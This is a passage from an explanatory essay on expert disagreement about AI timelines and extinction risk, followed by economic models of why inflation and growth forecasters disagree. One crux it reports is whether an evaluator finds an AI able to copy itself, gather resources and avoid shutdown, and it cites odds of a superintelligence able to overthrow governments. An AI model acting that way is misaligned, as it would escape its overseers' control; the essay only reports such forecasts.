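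Timelines can't explain much of the disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. If that requires AGI, and AGI had about a 75% chance of arriving by then, they were giving extinction a chance of roughly 0.5% in worlds with AGI. Convincing them that AGI was certain would have raised their forecast from 0.38% to 0.5%, nowhere near the experts'. (This treats the group's medians as one person's views, so it is only approximate.)

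### Looking for questions that would change someone's mind

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why the two sides still disagreed. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 22 people took part. The median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, who were all experts in the field, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, who were mainly superforecasters.

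The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Each crux had to have an answer by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For each crux, participants estimated the risk of catastrophe again, assuming one answer and then the other.

An invented pair, Farah and Gus, shows how a crux could close a gap.

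| | Chance the answer is yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Gus | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |

The two sides start about 18 percentage points apart. A "yes" would leave them 20 points apart, because it would worry both, while a "no" would leave them 9 points apart. If the chance of a "yes" is 30%, halfway between their estimates, they should expect a gap of about 12 points afterwards, a third smaller than before.

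Much of that reduction depends on the two disagreeing about how likely a "yes" is. If they had agreed on that, and Farah had remained the more worried of the two whatever the answer, the expected gap would have been the same as the original gap. A good crux is therefore a question on which the two sides make different predictions, not just one that both think is important.

The real cruxes did far worse than this. One of the best would close about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap, or 5%. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study. So either no single fact from the next few years would settle the disagreement, or the participants didn't find it in two months of searching.

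Again, this was a study of risk. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. This agreement is loose, since someone who expects such AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 could both say 90%.

Their forecasts over a longer period suggest that timing did matter. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights sceptics who see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median forecast for severe harm from AI over that period was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, many sceptics seem to have doubted that disaster would happen this century more than they doubted that it could ever happen.

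### Kokotajlo and Erdil

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, deals more directly with timelines. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, debates Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's growth model, who now works at Google DeepMind. In his introduction, Patel says they disagree mainly about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%.

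Their own wording is slightly different. Erdil gives 10–20% for such an explosion over the next three years, or almost to the end of 2029. Kokotajlo gives explicit odds for an earlier step. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

Erdil traces the disagreement to the *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI developers' computing power is fixed and their real-world data is roughly fixed. Better AI uses both more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues until ten years of progress takes something like six months.

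Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research done per month, and the first doubling takes six months. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4, so progress keeps speeding up. If each needs three times as much, the second takes nine months and progress slows down. The first doubling takes six months in both cases, so past data can't show which is right, as with superexponential time horizons.

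Erdil says the evidence isn't good enough to give the explosive case a high probability. Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. So he would treat a list of things AI can't do in 2026 as weak evidence about 2028, while someone who doubts the acceleration would see the same items as obstacles.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their odds aren't hugely different, and the variance calculation supports them. If we take 20% for Erdil and assume 55% for Kokotajlo, their disagreement makes up about 13% of the total variance, and the rest is each man's own uncertainty. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. These dates sound much further apart than the probabilities do, partly because the dates are for different events.

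Erdil and Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, disagree about the same loop. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year unless developers slow down. Erdil gives lower odds even for three years, and he also names the software-only singularity as his main difference with Christiano.

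### Other accounts of what is missing

When Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, they had an earlier version of this argument in its *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Both forecast when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median was 10–15 years away and Erdil's was at least 30. Their disagreement illustrates Sarma and colleagues' observation that people with the same employer and the same data can reach different timelines.

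Barnett argued that game-playing, language and mathematics had each looked hard until developers applied enough computation and the right training, after which progress was fast. He thought perhaps only one or two such areas remained, including agency, the ability to carry out plans in changing circumstances. Erdil expected more obstacles to appear. He pointed out that computation had grown about a billionfold in the previous decade, a pace that can't continue for long, and that the remaining growth might solve a problem other than agency.

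One of his examples was a puzzle with 16 files, one of which contains a password. If any file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, but language models of the time opened files more or less at random. Erdil thought this revealed a deep gap in systems that could recall obscure theorems. Barnett saw such failures as engineering problems that developers might fix within years. Sharing this example couldn't settle the argument because they disagreed about how such failures usually turn out.

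Erdil has since shortened his timeline considerably. In an earlier interview with Patel, the heading over his forecast was "AGI will take another 3 decades", well beyond his 2040 date for full automation. Before that, he had brought forward his forecast for AI that can do any remote job, because AI's mathematical ability and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He seems to have been persuaded more by events than by people who disagreed with him.

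Some researchers think AI needs a different kind of system. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Shapira interviews Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, who researches "brain-like AGI" and expects it to be the next generation of AI after today's language models. On this view, METR's time horizons measure how far the current kind of system has come, but give little evidence of when somebody will make the next kind work. A new measurement that moves the forecast of someone who extrapolates the trend by a year may therefore reasonably leave Byrnes's unchanged.

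People who find fault with current AI don't always expect long timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes that can be used to sort these positions: whether scaling up current approaches is enough, how fast AI transforms society once it is capable, and how suddenly capabilities improve. Byrnes differs from the trend-followers on the first. Karger and colleagues' economists differ mainly on the second, and Kokotajlo and Erdil on the third.

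The grouping is useful but needs care. Language models drafted most of the review, and they may well have reproduced the camps already described in the public debate they were trained on. Finding out how many experts belong to each camp would take a survey. The cruxes also overlap. Someone who thinks current methods are insufficient might still expect AI to find the missing method, in which case their answer to the first question depends on their answer to the third.

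### Whether the division is really about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The strong version of transformationalism treats the change as inevitable, while the weak version treats it as likely. They argue that the camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run, and that technical knowledge isn't the main source of the division.

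They trace the last of these beliefs back to 1904, when the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from how quickly coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more careful version. He accepts that progress in each technology speeds up and then levels off, but argues that a new technology takes over each time, so overall progress stays exponential.

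Kurzweil's version helps explain why experts might still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If language models stopped improving tomorrow, he could say that the next technology was about to take over. A sceptic who remembers decades of broken promises can be just as hard to persuade, because each success in a narrow field looks like the start of another disappointment.

The tournament results lend Fisher and Severini some support. One team wrote, in material that Hadshar collected, that its members were divided mainly between those who projected recent trends and those who took the long view, which included about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI. Neither approach requires much technical knowledge. Specialising in AI didn't seem to matter much either. The nine AI experts who forecast a date for "advanced AI" had a median of 2046, the same as the whole group of 23 or 24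 experts, most of whom worked on other threats.

But the argument applies better to whether AGI will transform society than to when. Kokotajlo and Erdil are both transformationalists by this definition, yet they disagree about how much research a fixed stock of computing power can support, which is a technical question even if nobody can answer it yet. Evidence can also inform beliefs about history. Davidson's choice of 11 earlier projects was debatable, but he could count how long they took. It seems fairer to say that experts rely on historical patterns when they lack technical evidence, and that they have little of it for dates decades away.

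### Why argument didn't work

The tournament may have failed to produce agreement because of its format. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual tournament format suits this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Forecasters have less reason to change a bad forecast for 2100 than a bad forecast for next year, which would soon make them look foolish.

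Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this mattered because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely as the risk of embarrassment faded. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would give them little reason to reconsider. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts could have an explanation other than bias, though, since a person who expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress would also give ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100.

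Lack of effort was another problem. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described hastily written notes, teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and replies that took more than a week. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and had forgotten the details by the time anyone answered. Another thought the arguments were too complicated for comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Commenters also cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

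Low effort probably explains part of the result, but the institute found that few people changed their minds even among those who worked hardest. Low effort is even less likely to explain the result of the adversarial collaboration. It had far fewer participants, who concentrated on one subject and were explicitly asked to find out why they disagreed, and they ended up nearly as far apart as they began.

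Distrust may have done more to prevent agreement. One participant suspected that experts rated the danger too high and superforecasters too low, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The groups did come from different circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' shared ties to this movement could also explain why those who studied other threats gave the same date for advanced AI as the AI experts did. Neither group's forecasting record could settle the argument either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

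None of this shows that social loyalty caused the disagreement. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such meetings, and the tournament had no comparison group whose members argued without knowing who was an expert. Some teams also still deferred to others' forecasts, citing Cotra's and Metaculus's as reasons to expect AGI sooner.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes from the adversarial collaboration that differences in information can't explain the disagreement, because so much exposure to new facts and opposing views would have moved people more. He is mostly right about published information. If participants already knew the public evidence, it wasn't what divided them, and if they learned it during the study, it didn't change their minds.

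The tournament's evidence is less convincing about knowledge that people can't or won't share. A researcher may sense which problems more computation will solve without being able to explain why in a comment thread, and company staff may have seen results they aren't allowed to describe. The tournament's forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and anyone who had already used it inside the company knew something the other participants couldn't have learned from four months of argument.

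## Why forecasters with similar information disagree: models from economics

Professional forecasters of growth and inflation read the same official statistics, can look up one another's past forecasts, and find out within a year or two who was right. They still disagree, and economists have long argued about how much of the disagreement comes from differences in information and how much from differences in interpretation.

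In the simplest theory they wouldn't disagree at all. Let *z* be next year's inflation and *F* the information available today. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is

forecast = E[*z* | *F*]

If all forecasters have the same *F* and use the right model to compute this average, they get the same number, so the spread is zero at every horizon. Economists call this full-information rational expectations.

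Surveys contradict the assumption that forecasters have full information. Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers (2004) compared several American surveys in *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations*. In December 2002, the middle half of economists' forecasts for inflation in 2003 ran from 1.5% to 2.5%. The middle half of consumers' forecasts ran from 0% to 5%, and one consumer in ten expected at least 10%. The median forecasts also had avoidable errors. On average, about half of one year's error carried over to the next, whereas with full information, one year's error wouldn't help to predict the next.

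Economists have four main explanations for the disagreement, and more than one of them may be true.

### Out-of-date information

In the *sticky-information* model, people forecast sensibly but not continuously, because gathering and digesting news takes effort. Each month a random fraction λ of them update, and the rest keep their old forecasts. The share of people whose information is *k* months old is λ(1 − λ)^*k*, so the average forecast is

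average = λ × Σ (1 − λ)^*k* × E[*z* | information from *k* months ago]

If λ is 0.1, people update every ten months on average, and 28% of them haven't updated for at least a year.

Suppose everyone expects 10% inflation, and then the central bank changes its policy so that the right forecast is 4%. After one month, a tenth of people have switched to 4%, and the standard deviation of the forecasts is 1.8 percentage points. It peaks at 3 points after about seven months, when roughly half have switched, and falls to 1.6 points after two years. During the transition the forecasts form two clusters, even though everyone uses the same model.

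Something similar happened when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979. He brought inflation down from 11% to 4% over three years. Mankiw and colleagues show that consumers' inflation expectations fell slowly, spread out as they fell, and for a while formed two rough clusters. Outside economists also disagreed more during this period, but the range of forecasts among the Federal Reserve's own policymakers hardly changed. This fits the model, since the policymakers presumably all knew at once what they had decided.

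It also fits another explanation, which is that people had different views of how central banks behave. Someone who had heard all about Volcker's policy but didn't believe he would stick to it would have gone on expecting high inflation, and reading the news more often wouldn't have changed that view.

Mankiw and colleagues also tested the model on half a century of data. They estimated a statistical model of American inflation, interest rates and output, used it to calculate what someone with information of each age would have forecast, and mixed the results in the proportions above. With λ at 0.1, the predicted spread correlated at 0.66 with the actual spread among the economists in one survey, and was too wide by only 0.18 percentage points on average. They had chosen λ to maximize this correlation, so it is less impressive than it looks. The near match in average width is better evidence,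 because they hadn't chosen λ to produce it.

The model does worse for consumers, whose actual spread was about 4 percentage points wider than predicted. Random updating also can't explain why some groups differ systematically. Mankiw and colleagues cite a survey in Ohio in which women, single people and people with low incomes expected higher inflation than others. If everyone were equally likely to have missed the latest news, these differences should disappear in a large sample.

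Sticky information implies that people agree about the distant future, provided that the economy always returns to the same long-run levels. Hearing about last month's rise in oil prices should make little difference to someone's forecast for ten years from now. The model also implies that nobody stays unusually optimistic for long, because someone whose forecast is above average because they missed some news moves back towards the average the next time they update.

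### Private signals

The *noisy-information* model assumes that everyone updates all the time but nobody sees the economy clearly. Each forecaster *i* receives a private signal, which equals the true state of the economy plus some random error, and moves part of the way towards it:

new forecast = old forecast + *G* × (signal − old forecast)

*G* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when signals are more reliable. Suppose two forecasters, Hana and Ivo, both expect growth of 2%. Hana talks to busy manufacturers and gets a signal of 3%, while Ivo talks to worried shopkeepers and gets 1%. If *G* is 0.5, Hana's new forecast is 2.5% and Ivo's is 1.5%.

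Their disagreement is about the present, so it matters less the further ahead they look. If a tenth of any unusual growth fades each month, only 8% of it is left after two years, so their one-point gap shrinks to 0.08 points in a two-year forecast. The gap also doesn't last long, because next month they both receive new signals with new errors, and Ivo may then be the optimist.

Unlike under sticky information, a large public event does not change the spread of forecasts here. If growth falls by 4 points, everyone's signal falls by 4 points and everyone's forecast by 2, so Hana and Ivo stay as far apart as before.

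Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2012), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us about Information Rigidities?*, tested both kinds of model on surveys of consumers, firms, central bankers and professional forecasters. After unexpected economic events, average forecasts at first adjusted less than full information would have justified, as both kinds of model predict.

The same two economists later proposed a simple test, which Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, describe and extend. It takes survey forecasts and estimates

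forecast error = *a* + *b* × latest forecast revision

If news justifies a revision of 1 point and the average forecast moves by *G*, an error of 1 − *G* remains, so *b* should be (1 − *G*)/*G*. When *G* is 0.5, *b* is 1. Under sticky information the formula is the same, with λ in place of *G*, so we can't tell from a positive *b* whether people missed the news or saw it and were cautious. The prediction holds only for average forecasts. Hana is right to discount her signal, because half of what surprises her may be error. But these errors largely cancel across many forecasters, so their average forecast should have moved further than it did.

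Frydman and Stillwagon estimated the equation separately for 24 professional forecasters of American inflation, using their forecasts from 1969 to 2014. The values of *a* and *b* changed over time, which none of the seven rational and psychological theories they considered allows. They show that if the economy itself moves between different regimes, *b* can be positive or negative even when forecasters have full information. The usual evidence for slow-moving information is therefore weaker than it seemed. Frydman and Stillwagon suspect that forecasters change their methods when the economy changes in ways nobody could foresee, but rejecting the seven theories doesn't establish this. Forecasters might also change methods after making errors, as in the model that Assenza, Heemeijer and colleagues (2013) fitted to laboratory forecasts in *Individual Expectations and Aggregate Macro Behavior*.

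### Different priors and models

Hana and Ivo could also disagree because they expect the economy to settle down in different places. In the model that Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, propose, each forecaster *i* has a *prior*, μᵢ, which is a belief about the normal level of inflation or growth. The forecaster mixes it with a forecast based on recent data:

forecast = *w* × μᵢ + (1 − *w*) × data-based forecast

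*w* = *M* / (κ² + *M*)

*M* is the average squared error of the data-based forecast, and κ is smaller for people who trust their priors more. Data-based forecasts are less accurate at longer horizons, so *M* rises and the prior gets more weight.

Suppose Hana thinks inflation tends towards 3%, Ivo thinks it tends towards 2%, and they have identical data. Patton and Timmermann estimate that κ² is about 0.35 for American inflation. If the data-based forecast for two years ahead typically misses by 1 percentage point, *w* is 1/1.35, or 0.74, and the two forecasts differ by 0.74 points. Three months before the year ends, most of its inflation has already happened. Patton and Timmermann estimate that *w* is then only 0.05, so the forecasts differ by 0.05 points.

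Hana's forecast stays above Ivo's every year until one of them changes their mind about the long run. A public event that gives them no information about the long run leaves most of their disagreement in place, unless it makes recent data a poor guide to what comes next. In that case, both put more weight on their priors and their forecasts move further apart.

A prior in this sense may represent a whole forecasting model. Two economists could use different equations for long-run growth. They could also use the same equation with data from different periods, because only one thinks the economy changed permanently in 1990. Patton and Timmermann's data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

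Even a lot of data may not bring Hana and Ivo into agreement if they also disagree about what the data mean. Suppose the official price index shows 3% inflation month after month. Hana trusts the index, while Ivo believes it overstates inflation by a percentage point. Each new month of 3% then supports both Hana's belief that inflation is 3% and Ivo's belief that it is 2%.

### Forecasts that differ from beliefs

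All three models so far assume that people report what they believe. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2025) question this assumption and examine how far published forecasts differ from beliefs, and why. One possible reason is that revising a forecast in public is awkward. A forecaster who has changed their mind may leave the old number up for months and then move it in one jump, which looks the same as sticky information to anyone reading the survey.

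Rewards can also distort forecasts, and the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed two kinds. In a contest that pays only the most accurate forecaster, people have a reason to exaggerate whatever is distinctive in their own information. Forecasters who mainly want clients to think they are well informed are tempted to move their forecasts towards what everyone already expected.

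A simple formula, which is cruder than their theory, covers both cases. Suppose a forecaster chooses a report that minimises

(report − belief)² + *c* × (report − average)²

The best report is then average + (belief − average)/(1 + *c*). If the average forecast is 2% and Hana believes 3%, she reports 2.5% when *c* is 1, because standing out is penalized. When *c* is −0.5, standing out is rewarded, so she reports 4%.

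If *c* is the same for everyone at all horizons, strategic reporting narrows or widens the pattern of spread without changing its shape. The pattern after a public event also depends on *c*, because forecasters who fear standing out will move together and those who want to stand out won't. A bank whose clients like good news may stay above the average for as long as it has those clients, so its forecasts are hard to tell apart from a sincere optimist's.

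Contests can even lead people who agree completely to give different forecasts. If ten forecasters all believe that growth will be about 2%, and a newspaper gives a prize to whoever comes closest, each can expect a tenth of the prize when they all say 2%. A forecaster who says 2.2% instead wins the whole prize whenever growth is above 2.1%. If there is a 40% chance of that, the dishonest forecast has four times the expected winnings of the honest one.

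### What happens to the spread as the date approaches

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about forecasts for distant dates and about the same person's forecasts over time. The predictions in the table are for an economy that returns to fixed long-run levels.

| | Spread at short horizons | Spread at long horizons | Spread after a large public event | How long one person stays above or below average |
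|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky information | Depends on how much recent news people missed | Close to zero | Widens, then narrows | Until they update |
| Noisy information | Depends on errors in private signals | Close to zero | Hardly changes | Months |
| Different priors or models | Small | Large | Widens if people trust recent data less | Years |
| Strategic reporting | Narrower or wider than beliefs | Narrower or wider than beliefs | Depends on whether standing out pays | As long as the incentive lasts |

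Patton and Timmermann tested the effect of the horizon directly. They used a monthly Consensus Economics survey in which an average of 26 private-sector forecasters predict US growth and inflation for the current calendar year and the next. Each year from 1991 to 2008 therefore has 24 rounds of forecasts, made from two years to one month before the year ends. Following one target year as it approaches keeps the event the same. If they had compared different years at a single horizon, a change in the spread of forecasts might only have meant that the economy had become calmer.

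| Months before the end of the year | Standard deviation of growth forecasts | Standard deviation of inflation forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

(The figures are percentage points, averaged over the 18 years.)

Forecasters disagree most when they know least about the year in question. The spread of growth forecasts hardly changes during the first twelve months of forecasting, then falls sharply. If private information were the main cause of disagreement, the spread should be smaller at long horizons, because current conditions reveal little about growth that far ahead. By Patton and Timmermann's estimates, 89% of any unusual growth carries over from one month to the next, so only about 6% of it is left after two years.

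Individual forecasters whose predictions are high or low relative to others' also tend to stay that way. Patton and Timmermann sorted forecasters each year into a low, a middle and a high third. If positions were random, a forecaster would have a 33% chance of being in the same third a year later. For growth forecasts made more than a year ahead, 58% of the low third and 66% of the high third stayed where they were. For inflation, the figures were 60% and 70%. The group also did not converge during the 18 years.

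They then fitted a model with both private signals and different priors, which matched the data for growth well. Removing the private signals made almost no difference to the fit, but removing the differences in priors made the fit poor at every horizon except the shortest. They conclude that forecasters disagree mainly because of their priors or models.

This convinces me that priors matter for growth, but I'm less convinced that information doesn't. The estimate of the error in private signals about inflation is 0.49, with a standard error of 14, so the test could hardly have detected private signals even if they mattered. The model also assumes that every forecaster gets the same reading of last month's economy, because they can see one another's earlier forecasts. A private signal is therefore out of date within a month and can't have much effect on long-range forecasts, however large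 it is. For inflation, the estimated persistence is 98% a month instead of 89%. About 63% of an unusual reading would then survive for two years, which undermines the argument that differences in information must fade.

The inflation model also failed a test of its overall fit, because forecasters disagreed too much near the end of the year. With a month to go, the spread in inflation forecasts was nearly as large as the typical error of the average forecast. For growth, the spread was only about a quarter of the typical error. Forecasters who want to minimise their squared errors and have almost all the relevant data shouldn't disagree this much about inflation. Exaggeration for effect could explain it, although Patton and Timmermann don't test for that. They do mention evidence that forecasters differ in how much they mind guessing too high or too low, which explains some of the spread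 in inflation forecasts.

Recessions offer another test, since everyone hears about them. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that the spread in forecasts of GDP, consumption, investment and unemployment widens by about 40% in recessions. A simple noisy-information model doesn't predict this, because in that model bad news shifts everyone's forecast equally. Sticky-information models do predict it, and so do models with different priors if forecasters trust recent data less in a crisis. Patton and Timmermann get a good fit for growth with different priors, but they didn't compare that explanation with sticky information.

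### Disagreement about the long run without different models

Forecasters could all use the same model and still disagree about the distant future if the long-run level changes over time. *Fundamental Disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2013) develops this idea using forecasts from 1986 to 2013 in a survey of about 50 financial and consulting firms. The longest-range forecasts look 6 to 11 years ahead.

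The spread is the average of the ten highest forecasts minus the average of the ten lowest. It was still well above zero at the longest horizon, but how it changed with the horizon depended on what was being forecast. Forecasts of growth were closer together for the distant future than for the next quarter, while forecasts of inflation were about as far apart at all horizons. For the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls, the spread grew with the horizon.

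The growth result seems to contradict Patton and Timmermann's because the two results are about forecasts of different things. As a calendar year approaches its end, more of its growth has already happened, so forecasts of that year's growth must converge. Growth in the next quarter is still to come, and it is more volatile than average growth over several years.

The interest rate is the most interesting case because anyone can look up today's value. In Andrade and colleagues' model, each variable has a temporary part that fades and a permanent part that drifts. Forecasters can't observe the two parts separately, so when interest rates fall, one attributes the drop to a passing slump and another to a lasting change in the economy. They agree on the current rate and roughly on next quarter's, but they disagree widely about the next decade's. The model also has to include growth and inflation,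 since people's views about those affect where they expect interest rates to settle.

The forecasters in this model all know how the economy works and have equally good information on average. In one version they update at different times, and in the other they receive different signals. Both versions reproduce the patterns across horizons, so a wide spread in long-horizon forecasts doesn't by itself prove that people have different models.

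Andrade and colleagues give another argument against fixed differences between forecasters. If some people had better models, they should beat the average forecast year after year, and other studies find that hardly anyone does. But different models can be equally accurate. If true long-run inflation is 2.5%, Hana's 3% and Ivo's 2% are equally wrong, and their average beats both.

Following individual forecasters for many years would be a better test. Suppose forecasters who share a model correct 2% of their error about long-run growth each month. Ignoring new errors, someone who starts a point too high is still 0.78 points too high after a year but only 0.09 after ten years. A forecaster with a fixed prior stays just as far off. Patton and Timmermann's comparison of one year with the next can't distinguish these two forecasters. They also plot the average positions of four organisations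 over 18 years, and some were consistently high or low in their longest-range forecasts, which slightly favours fixed priors. Andrade and colleagues couldn't run the test because their survey publishes only group averages for long-run forecasts.

Both versions of their shared-model account also predicted much less year-to-year variation in long-run disagreement than the 2013 paper found. In the published article, *Fundamental disagreement* (2016), Andrade, Crump and colleagues propose a more general model of imperfect information that they say can explain all their main findings together.

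Three of the same economists have also tried the other approach. In *Fundamental Disagreement about Monetary Policy and the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, Cao, Crump and colleagues let investors hold different beliefs about the long-run level of interest rates, and report that this fits the yields on American government bonds. Writing on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Crump and Eusepi attribute about half of the disagreement over medium-term interest rates to views about their long-run level, and the other half to views about inflation and growth. They think it is hard to tell whether the economy has changed permanently. This makes the difference between information and priors small, because when the data can't settle a question for decades, a forecaster who is still learning the answer behaves much like one who has already made up their mind.

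### Giving people the same facts

Experiments can remove differences in information instead of estimating them. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Peter Andre and his co-authors asked American households and experts to predict how hypothetical shocks, such as a rise in interest rates, would affect inflation and unemployment. Everyone received the same details of the shock and the same recent figures for inflation and unemployment. Their predictions still varied widely, and people disagreed even about whether inflation would rise or fall.

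People disagreed partly because they thought of different mechanisms. A rise in interest rates discourages borrowing and spending, which should lower inflation. It also makes loans more expensive for firms, which might raise their prices to cover the cost. Someone who thinks only of the first effect and someone who thinks only of the second are using different models, and sharing more data about current inflation would not make them agree.

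This is the most direct evidence that people apply different models to the same facts. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement among professional forecasters has this cause, since professionals have more time than survey respondents to think of both effects. It also complicates the idea of a fixed prior, because a person whose forecast depends on which mechanism they happen to remember might use a different model next month.

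Federal Reserve meetings are close to a natural version of the experiment. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes how all the members of the Fed's interest-rate committee receive the same briefing, including detailed staff forecasts, and still hold persistently different views. But their disagreement is about the right policy. Two members could expect the same inflation and differ only in how much unemployment they would accept to reduce it, so this is weaker evidence about forecasting models.

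The Federal Reserve and financial markets offer a cleaner comparison, because both predict the same interest rates. Amodeo (2026) finds no systematic sign that the Federal Reserve knows more than markets about its own plans, and the expectations implied by market prices were more accurate than the staff forecasts. This is evidence against the explanation that the two disagree because one is well informed and the other is not. They could still disagree because they use different models or because they have different but equally good information.

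A single survey may also contain several kinds of forecaster. Assenza and colleagues cite work by Damjan Pfajfar and Emiliano Santoro, who analyzed different parts of the range of inflation forecasts separately. Some people more or less repeated recent inflation, some came close to rational expectations, and others learned from the data but updated only occasionally. A model that assumes everyone forecasts the same way might fit the group's average fairly well but misdescribe most of its members.

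## Switching between forecasting rules after errors: the model and its tests

The mix of forecasting rules that survey respondents use can change from year to year. Someone who predicts that inflation will stay at its recent rate may switch to another rule after a large error. If many people switch, the group's forecasts change even though the rules haven't. In 1997 William Brock and Cars Hommes proposed a model of this process that economists now call the heuristic switching model.

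*A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2018) describes the original example, a market for a crop that takes a season to grow. Farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. They can assume that the last price will continue, which takes no effort, or work out the coming price from how the market operates and how many other farmers use each rule, which takes time and information.

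When the price is near its normal level, both rules give about the same forecast, so the accurate one isn't worth paying for and farmers gradually switch to the simple one. But the market is unstable when most farmers use the simple rule. They plant more after a high price, which makes the price collapse, and less after a low price, which makes it soar. Their forecast errors grow until the accurate rule is worth its cost. Enough farmers then return to it to stabilize the market, and the cycle repeats.

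Let *U*ⱼ be the recent performance of rule *j*, minus its cost. The share of people who use the rule follows a logit formula:

*n*ⱼ = exp(β*U*ⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(β*U*ₖ)

The sum runs over all the rules, so the shares add up to 1. The parameter β ≥ 0, called the *intensity of choice*, sets how strongly people respond to differences in performance.

Suppose a rule's performance is minus its squared error. The accurate rule makes no errors but costs 1, so its *U* is always −1. The simple rule is free, and its *U* is 0 in a calm market and −4 in a turbulent one.

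| Intensity of choice | Share using the accurate rule, calm market | Share using the accurate rule, turbulent market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 57% |
| 1 | 27% | 95% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% |
| Infinite | 0% | 100% |

When the intensity of choice is zero, people ignore performance and divide evenly between the rules. When it is very high, nearly everyone uses whichever rule has just done best, even if the difference was tiny. The cycles in Brock and Hommes's model arise only when the intensity of choice or the cost of the accurate rule is high. Otherwise, enough people keep paying for the accurate rule in calm times to hold the price steady.

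### Four rules, memory and inertia

*Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) adapts the model to laboratory experiments in which people predicted the price of an asset. When they predicted a price, the latest one they knew was from two periods earlier. The model gives them four forecasting rules, none of which costs anything to use.

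| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × latest price + 0.35 × the rule's previous forecast |
| Weak trend | latest price + 0.4 × latest price change |
| Strong trend | latest price + 1.3 × latest price change |
| Anchoring and adjustment | halfway between the latest price and the average of all past prices, + latest price change |

Each rule has a score, which the model updates whenever a new price appears:

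new score = −(price − forecast)² + η × old score

The memory parameter η sets how much weight past errors keep. If η is 0, only the latest error counts. At 0.7, the value Anufriev and Hommes use, an error from three periods ago still has about a third of its original weight.

The scores then determine the shares:

new share = δ × old share + (1 − δ) × exp(β × score) ÷ Σ exp(β × score)

Here δ is inertia, the fraction of people who stick with their rule each period without reconsidering it. Anufriev and Hommes set δ to 0.9, so a tenth of people reconsider each period. They set β to 0.4. They found all three values by trial and error.

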